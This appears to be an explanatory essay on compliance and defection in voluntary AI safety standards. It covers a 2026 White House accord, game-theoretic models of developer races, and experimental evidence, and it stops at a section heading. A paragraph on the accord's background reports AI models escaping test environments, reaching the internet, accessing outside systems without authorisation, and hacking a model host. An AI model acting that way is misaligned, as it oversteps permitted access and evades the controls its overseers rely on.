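# Compliance and Defection in Voluntary AI Safety Standards

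## Voluntary AI safety standards and who has accepted them

Voluntary AI safety standards are rules that developers accept without being legally required to. They cover the testing, protection and release of AI systems. Some companies write their own, and industry groups and governments write others. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the Trump administration relies on developers' voluntary cooperation instead of mandatory safety requirements.

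Following a safety rule takes a company time and money, and a rival that ignores the rule saves both. Does this make a voluntary standard least stable when most developers comply, because a lone defector then gains the most over its rivals? What detection, penalties and membership terms would make compliance the better choice?

### What a standard asks of a frontier developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and DeepSeek in China. A model learns its behaviour from vast amounts of data rather than from rules programmers write line by line, so the developer cannot know what a new model will do without trying it out.

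Most standards start with testing. Before release, staff or outside evaluators check whether the model can help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also check its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Testing takes specialists and computing power, and the developer earns nothing from the finished model while it goes on. If the tests find a danger, the developer has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running filters over its conversations. Filters use more computing power and block some customers' harmless questions. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model. Guarding them well means giving fewer employees access, which slows research.

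Reporting takes little effort but can hurt a developer later, because describing its failures gives information to its competitors and to its opponents in court. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident, and quotes Anthropic's prospectus for investors, which warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

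Some standards also require delay, and companies care about even a few weeks. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier version set the period at 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avert heavier oversight. The industry pushed back even though the review was voluntary in both versions and any company could have declined the delay.

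Developers sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Three kinds of voluntary standard

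The simplest kind of voluntary standard is a company's own safety framework. Anthropic published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of danger, for instance by giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic must have matching security and safeguards in place. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can amend the policy. It has since amended it to make some of its promises depend on what competitors do.

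In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises at the same time, usually with a government as host. No signatory can change the pledge alone, though any of them can stop keeping it. At the White House in July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks that state what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

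A voluntary code has more force when law refers to it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with fines for breaches. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way of meeting those duties. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show it by other means. Because the duties apply whether or not a company signs, a developer avoids much less by refusing the Code than by refusing a pledge.

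### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The most recent large pledge followed a summer of security incidents involving AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar escapes. Pressure for binding rules was also growing abroad. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

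In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading developers were cooperating with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the accord after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, and sent round a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, bases this account on reports by Semafor and Politico.

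Six executives signed alongside Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use to train their models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among the more than 30 people at the table, but neither company signed. Microsoft's absence from the signatories stands out because, as New Vision notes, it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer is a party either, although Trump described AI that day as a race with China in which there would be no "second place".

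The document runs to fewer than 400 words. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of them. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
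2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees to it that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The last paragraph says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

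All four layers concern a company's procedures. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Musk, who had just signed it, said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". In New Vision's report, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He still saw some value in the text, because a company cannot simply ignore a public promise while calls for regulation are getting louder.

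It is hard to tell how much the accord changes. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised them earlier. In those cases, a company has to do almost nothing extra to comply and would gain little by defecting. Such an accord could hold for years without showing that its members would keep a more demanding one.

A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, now oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) covers the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October. That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them, Emil Michael, took on the job of building a system for developers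 to report breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies again. The White House then published this schedule:

| Date | What each company has undertaken to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
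| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have set the minimum that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the board's independent committee to check how well the company is keeping the accord |

The last item is worded more softly than the rest. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" the minimum standards but "will aim to" have the committee meet by that day. A company can meet the auditor deadline simply by hiring one, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, nobody has yet defined the "critical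 areas" that the controls are to cover, and the safeguards have no deadline for full operation. Faisal adds that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Microsoft, which did not sign, helped found the forum.

The pledges were still voluntary as of 6 December 2026, and none of the scheduled dates had arrived. The schedule makes part of the accord checkable. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, although they would struggle to prove that its controls are not "robust".

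### Compliance and two kinds of defection

Compliance means doing what an accepted standard requires, not just signing it. Anthropic complied with its own policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so Anthropic put the stricter security and safeguards in place without waiting for a definite answer. An accident is not in itself a breach, since a model may escape from its test environment even when the developer has done everything a rule demands. A developer that skips the required tests has defected, even if no accident follows.

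Concealed defection means breaking a standard while claiming to follow it. A signatory of the accord would be doing this if it told the White House that its external auditor was at work while keeping the auditor away from the model it was about to release. Real cases are hard to establish because companies have good reason to hide them. One that comes close surfaced on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported on OpenAI's internal emails. According to Duball's summary, executives had called for faster testing of a model, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before the Hugging Face hack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the executives "brushed aside" internal warnings. Testing without those checks would be concealed defection if OpenAI claimed at the time to follow a rule that required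 them. Neither account identifies such a rule, so they describe haste and poor judgement, and a breach is possible but unproven.

Open defection means leaving a standard, refusing to join it, or publicly weakening one's own version of it. Microsoft and Amazon are open defectors from the White House accord because they were at the lunch but did not sign. The term is not a judgment of how safe a company's models are. Both companies signed the 2023 pledge, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and either could hire an auditor at any time without joining anything. Meta publicly refused the EU Code in July 2025 but drafted the White House accord fourteen months later.

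When a company defects openly by staying out of a standard, its rivals know this and can decide whether to keep bearing the cost of complying themselves. A company that joins and defects in secret keeps the good reputation that comes with membership and avoids that cost, while its rivals go on complying because they believe that it does too.

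## What a developer gains by defecting when others comply

The argument that a voluntary standard is least stable when most developers comply has three premises:

1. Unsafe speed gives a private advantage. A developer that cuts its safety work keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the added risk.
2. The advantage is largest when the other developers comply, since none of them is then cutting the same corners.
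3. Breaches are hard to see, or cost the developer little when somebody does see them.

If all three are true, high compliance encourages defection, because each developer that starts complying increases what the others would gain by stopping, and no penalty offsets that gain.

A standard can collapse even if premise 2 is false, because developers would still defect if the gain from defecting were the same whatever their rivals did. Premise 2 adds that the temptation to defect grows as more developers comply, which would make the standard most vulnerable when compliance is nearly universal.

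### What would refute each premise

Being first is not always an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company entering a market late can build on the leader's research and knows more about customers and regulation. They say their own analysis focuses on pessimistic cases, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can push companies to release too early, but that companies may also wait and let their rivals experiment.

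Unsafe speed would not benefit a developer if releasing a few weeks early, after less testing, won it no lasting lead in customers, revenue or staff, or if it lost as much from accidents as it had gained. Askell and colleagues doubt that accidents would cause such large losses, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, and no company can pay for damage beyond its means. The industry's resistance to a 90-day government review suggests that companies think a few weeks matter, though they could be mistaken.

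Refuting premise 2 would require showing that the gain from defecting stays level or falls as compliance spreads. The order of events would be useful evidence. If developers mostly abandon a standard after a rival has done so, and seldom while everybody is complying, the temptation to defect probably grows as others defect. People's unsafe choices followed that pattern in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The order alone wouldn't settle the question, because several developers might be reacting to the same outside event.

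Premise 3 would fail if outsiders found most breaches quickly and the developers responsible lost more in fines, contracts or customers than they had gained. The premise also covers open defection, but in that case it depends entirely on developers losing little by leaving the standard.

### Six developers and a prize of 60

Suppose six developers split a market worth 60 in proportion to their speeds. A developer that complies has a speed of 1, and one that defects has a speed of 1.5. But each defector's carelessness also causes every developer, including the defector, an expected harm of 0.6 from accidents, for instance through lost public trust.

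When all six comply, each gets a sixth of 60, which is 10. If one of them defects, the combined speed rises to 6.5 and the defector's share to 60 × 1.5/6.5, or 13.85. Subtracting 0.6 for harm leaves 13.25. The developer's gain from defecting, meaning its payoff from defecting minus its payoff from complying, given what the others do, is 3.25. The same calculation for other numbers of defectors gives this table:

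| How many of the other five defect | Payoff from complying | Payoff from defecting | Gain from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.00 | 13.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 8.63 | 11.66 | 3.03 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 10.20 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 6.20 | 8.85 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 5.10 | 7.59 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 6.40 | 2.34 |

A developer gains by defecting in every row, and gains most in the top row. But if all six defect, each again has a sixth of the market and loses 3.6 to accidents, which leaves it with 6.4 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if all defect than if all comply.

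The gain shrinks moderately down the table because the same extra speed wins a developer less of the market when its rivals are fast too. A lone defector gains 3.25, and a developer whose five rivals have all defected still gains 2.34 by defecting too. Most of the incentive to defect would therefore remain even if premise 2 were false.

With only two developers, the effect disappears. If they split the same 60, defecting raises a developer's share from 30 to 36 when the other complies and from 24 to 30 when the other defects, a gain of 6 either way. The accident harm is also the same in both cases, so defecting is worth the same whether or not the other complies. In this kind of market, premise 2 holds only with at least three competitors.

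### The same developers in other games

If each defector imposes accident harm of less than 2.94 on everyone, a developer does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Above 3.85, defecting is never better. Between these values, the developers are in a game of chicken, in which each prefers to defect if the others comply and to comply if the others defect.

If the harm is 3.4 per defector, a developer gains 0.45 by defecting alone but loses 0.46 by joining five other defectors. A developer benefits from defecting as long as no more than two others defect, so high compliance erodes until the group settles at three defectors and three compliers. Each defector then gets 1.8 and each complier gets −2.2, whereas everyone would get 10 under full compliance.

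In the next case, the harm is again 0.6, and customers punish a lone defector. A business that dislikes one careless supplier can switch to any of five careful ones, which lowers the defector's payoff by 4. When several developers are careless, customers have less choice and do not punish them. A lone defector now gets 9.25, less than the 10 it would get by complying, but a developer whose rivals have all defected still gains 2.34 by joining them. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to comply if enough others do and to defect if they do not.

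Full compliance is stable in the assurance game as long as each developer acts alone and trusts the others to comply. Two developers that defected together would escape the customers' penalty and get 11.66 each. Suspicion that another developer is about to leave threatens the standard. Contrary to the argument's conclusion, the developers are safest when everyone is complying and knows it.

### Whales and lighthouses

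The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the general form of such problems in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He starts with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did, though many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. He then considers any choice between two options in which a person's payoff depends on how many others choose each. Two curves on his diagram show how the payoffs from joining a restraint and from staying out change as more people join.

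In a prisoner's dilemma with many people, the payoffs for joining and for staying out both rise as more people join, but the payoff for staying out is always higher. Schelling asks how many members a group needs before they are better off than if nobody had joined. In the six-developer example, the group needs four members, who get 7.37 each, compared with 6.4 each if everyone defects. The two developers who stay out get 11.66 each. A safety standard can therefore be worth having for its members even when others do better by staying out.

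The advantage of staying out can grow or shrink as more members join, and Schelling gives an example of each. When whalers agree to limit their catch, an outsider finds more whales the more the others hold back, so the reward for staying out grows. When shipowners split the cost of a lighthouse, each owner's share falls as more of them join, which makes joining easier.

Premise 2 treats AI safety like a whaling agreement. That seems right for market share, because customers who won't wait for a careful developer go to a fast one. But some safety costs are more like those of the lighthouse. If developers jointly paid for an outside testing body, each new member would lower the bill for the rest. The terms of a standard can therefore change how the temptation to defect varies with membership, although sharing the bill would have to save a developer a great deal of money to outweigh a lead in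 the market.

If the two curves cross, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. When joining pays more at low membership and staying out pays more at high membership, the group settles at the crossing point, as in the chicken game. When the reverse is true, there are two stable outcomes, everybody in or everybody out. Schelling observes that a group in the second situation may not need coercion, since it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to join.

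It is harder to expect others to comply when their choices are hidden. In Schelling's example, a person may prefer to go unarmed if others do, but cannot tell how many are armed if they conceal their guns. AI developers face a similar problem with each other's internal testing. Even in an assurance game, where each developer would willingly comply if the others did, secrecy could lead them to defect out of caution.

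### Five things that favour compliance

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four are payoffs, and the fifth is how far a company trusts the others. The example supplies a number for each payoff:

| Factor | Meaning | In the six-developer example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | The others will probably comply | A probability, *p* |
| Shared upside | Everyone does well if all comply | 10 |
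| Low exposure | Complying alone does little damage | 4.06 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone brings little | 13.25 |
| Shared downside | Everyone does badly if all defect | 6.40 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the other five developers either all comply, with probability *p*, or all defect. A developer should comply if *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 4.06 is greater than *p* × 13.25 + (1 − *p*) × 6.40, but this is false for every value of *p*. Trusting the others to comply slightly strengthens the incentive to defect, because the gain from defecting rises from 2.34 when a developer is sure the others will defect to 3.25 when it is sure they will comply.

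Askell and colleagues note that trust backfires in anti-coordination games such as chicken. The calculation shows that it also backfires in a prisoner's dilemma whenever premise 2 holds. In the assurance version, trust encourages compliance, as its advocates hope, and a developer should comply if it thinks the chance that the others will comply is above about 76 percent.

Whether building trust between companies is worth the effort therefore depends on which game they are in. Changing the payoffs is safer than relying on trust. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives two examples from electronics. A maker of USB connectors gains almost nothing by departing from the standard, because its product would not fit most devices (low advantage). When the EU required lead-free solder, companies that switched had little to fear from a company that didn't,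 because that company could not sell its goods in the EU (low exposure).

An AI model works just as well on the customer's computer if its developer skipped the safety tests. The developer therefore faces no automatic penalty, unlike a manufacturer whose plugs don't fit standard sockets. Somebody has to create the disadvantage deliberately, for example by making the tests a condition of sale.

The example also treats the choice as a single event, but developers release models repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. This lowers the long-run gain from defecting, but only for breaches that rivals discover.

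### Whether more competitors raise the danger

A standard's founders have to decide how many developers to bring in, and new developers may enter the market regardless. Race models differ on the effect of having more developers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no disaster occurs, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

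Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams rises. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

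The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five still raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent. With *μ* at 6, so that capability matters far more than cutting corners, the same increase lowers that chance from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

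Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes instead that the race is most reckless with two competitors and becomes less so with each additional one. In his model, every developer chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions give it a better chance of winning a prize, but if any developer's restrictions fall below an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits them all. In one worked case, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and the contest strongly favours the less restricted technology. Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors and 29 percent with six.

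The disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is harmed when a developer cuts safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team's AI never comes into use, so the team's carelessness does it no harm. Adding teams makes each one more likely to lose, and therefore more willing to take risks. In Polborn's model, a developer that triggers a catastrophe suffers from it whether or not it would have won. Adding competitors barely changes that harm, but it makes a little extra recklessness less likely to decide the contest.

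Polborn's result also requires the prize to be no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. The market of 60 shows why this matters. A developer that defects alone adds 6 to its share when it has one rival, 3.85 when it has five and 2.2 when it has eleven. If the loss it risks is fixed, its incentive to defect weakens as the number of rivals grows. But the gain rises from 20 to 38 to 44 percent of what the developer would otherwise earn, so if it mainly risks its own future profit, more rivals strengthen its incentive to defect.

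Later work tends to find that more competitors are worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It finds that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Polborn worked on both this model and the earlier one, so the two results are better read as answers to different questions than as a dispute. Developers in the earlier model have no budget to divide and can drop restrictions at no direct cost.

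*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period of very rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures are illustrative because Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fits the model to it.

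In Polborn's model, the risk depends only on the least restrained developer. Once one developer drops a restriction, the others can drop it too without adding any danger, so they all follow and end up as reckless as the most reckless developer.

This contradicts premise 2. Suppose that in the six-developer example a harm of 4 falls on everyone as soon as one developer defects, and further defections add no harm. The first defector loses 0.15, while the second gains 3.63. Full compliance is then stable, because a developer gains by defecting only after another has defected. So premise 2 is most plausible for risks that add up, such as many separate accidents, and least plausible for a single catastrophe that any one developer could cause.

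### The case that the AI race is no prisoner's dilemma

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements are consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because developers in both would rather slow down together than race together.

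*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. A side that wins the race gains *W*, and the other side loses the same amount. But with probability *q* the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides lose *D*.

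If the other side holds back, building has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the probability of doom, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. This is better than the payoff of 0 from holding back only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 percent. When *q* is above the limit, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But if the other side builds, holding back is a mistake, because it gives up the chance of winning without reducing the risk of doom.

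The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low and an assurance game when it is high. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. At that level of risk, an agreement to hold back could be stable if each side could verify the other's compliance. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any such agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is easy and the winner's advantage is so great.

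Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division using a more detailed model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, or pattern that neither firm would want to depart from. At middling risk, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing themselves. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is, even without government enforcement.

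The best reply is that a safety standard seldom makes a developer choose between doom and no doom. If a signatory of the White House accord kept its auditor away from one model, it would add a little risk and gain a few weeks. The relevant comparison is between the risk this breach adds and the lead it brings. The essay accepts that a low enough risk creates a prisoner's dilemma, so many everyday duties in a standard could be prisoner's dilemmas even if the race as a whole is not. But a smaller breach also brings a smaller lead, so the reply works only where the risk shrinks faster than the advantage.

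Gan's model shows how that can happen. With three developers, a common rule on research would stretch the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. But he finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to this slower pace would not hold. At that pace, most of the danger is already gone, so another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by only 0.25 percentage points. A developer acting for itself accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Its wish to be rewarded sooner accounts for 0.25 of those points. Another 0.5 arise because one developer's speed adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

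The model cannot settle the dispute, because Gan assumes that developers race at a 75 percent risk and then works out how strong the contest must be to explain it. Someone who doubts that they would race at such odds will also doubt the contest strength of 7.5 that he derives. His result does show that a standard could be weakest under full compliance for a reason other than premise 2, because speeding up a little adds the least danger when everyone is going slowly.

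Gan's answer on premise 2 depends on the size of the prize. If one developer slows down, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. They slow down too if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, as premise 2 implies. For small changes, the dividing line is a ratio of *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of developers. That ratio is 3 for three developers and 24 for six, so in a field of six, one developer's restraint would tempt the others to go faster unless the prize were more than 24 times what each keeps regardless of who wins.

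The case for a prisoner's dilemma is stronger when developers can conceal their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their newest capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that breaks the joint pace can then build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes the pace harder to sustain. Even if the risk of disaster stays the same, whether two developers keep a standard might therefore depend on whether they can see each other's work.

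## How people and AI models behave in experimental development races

Premise 2 is about payoffs, but people do not always choose the option with the highest payoff. Most evidence from experimental games suggests that players become less likely to defect when they see others complying, though it comes from students and online volunteers playing for small sums.

### A race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice. After the fifth round and every later round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending,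 so nobody knew which round would be the last.

In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the players shared if they tied. A winner who had been unsafe could lose everything, including the prize, but a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The winner's chance of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

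Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would predict unsafe play. The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, in a version the researchers added later.

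They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for what did predict unsafe play. The clearest predictor was the opponent's last move. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

Exploratory findings like this one need confirming with new data, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance. This one calls for particular caution because the ratio is only 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the regression the researchers planned in advance. That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

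The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just been unsafe, being behind was associated with a lower estimated chance of being unsafe again.

### The temptation to exploit a safe rival

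The players had good reason to exploit a safe opponent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under the rules. Two players who are always safe get 59 units each, half the prize plus 1 unit per round. If one plays unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 units. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. The expected payoff is therefore 99.4 units, about 40 more than from always playing safe.

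The next table gives the most that a player could gain over nine rounds by abandoning safe play, depending on what the rival does:

| Maximum risk | Gain if the rival is always safe | Gain if the rival is always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 51 | 56 |
| 60% | 44 | 22 |
| 90% | 40 | 11 |

In the two riskier versions, which 241 of the 338 people played, the payoffs fit premise 2 because a player had much more to gain by defecting against a safe rival than against an unsafe one. But people turned unsafe more often after seeing an unsafe move than after a safe one, the opposite of what that incentive would produce. This looks like conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as others do.

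However, self-interest could produce the same pattern. A player whose rival has just gained half a step must play unsafe to catch up, and a player who exploits a safe rival can expect the rival to retaliate. In Fernández Domingos and Han's strategic analysis, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy among the four they consider is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move, which is possible only because each player sees what the other has done.

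The game differs greatly from a decision by an AI company. The 100-unit prize was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. Unsafe play put only the player's own earnings at risk, whereas an AI accident can harm competitors and the public. Because each player had only one rival, the experiment also can't show whether the temptation to defect grows as the number of compliant developers rises from two to five. It is evidence that people respond to a competitor's recklessness with their own, but weak evidence of how strongly a board of directors would do so with billions of dollars at stake.

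### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Economists have studied conditional cooperation for longer in public-goods games, in which people decide how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or put it into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6.

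A student who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 12 however much the other three give, so premise 2 does not hold for the payoffs. If people still give more when others do, the reason must be their preferences or a misunderstanding of the game.

The students filled in a table saying how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. They played only once, so nobody could build a reputation or fear retaliation. Their answers fell into these groups:

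| Type | Share of students | Response to what the others give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | Give more when the others give more |
| Free riders | about 30% | Give nothing in every case |
| "Hump-shaped" contributors | 14% | Roughly match the others up to 10 tokens, then give less and less |

Only the hump-shaped contributors behaved as the argument about voluntary standards predicts, holding back more as cooperation became more complete. The free riders would have defected whatever others did. Other laboratories have found similar results. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, totaling more than 7,000 observations, and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who gave generously whatever others did were very rare.

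However, whether people return cooperation can depend on the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024), people played eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moved after the other. Most second movers returned cooperation in some games and exploited it in others. They returned it more often when defecting would gain them less, and when it would hurt the other player more. So if the gain from defecting grows as more developers comply, some developers that would have returned the others' restraint may stop doing so.

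### How a few free riders unravel cooperation

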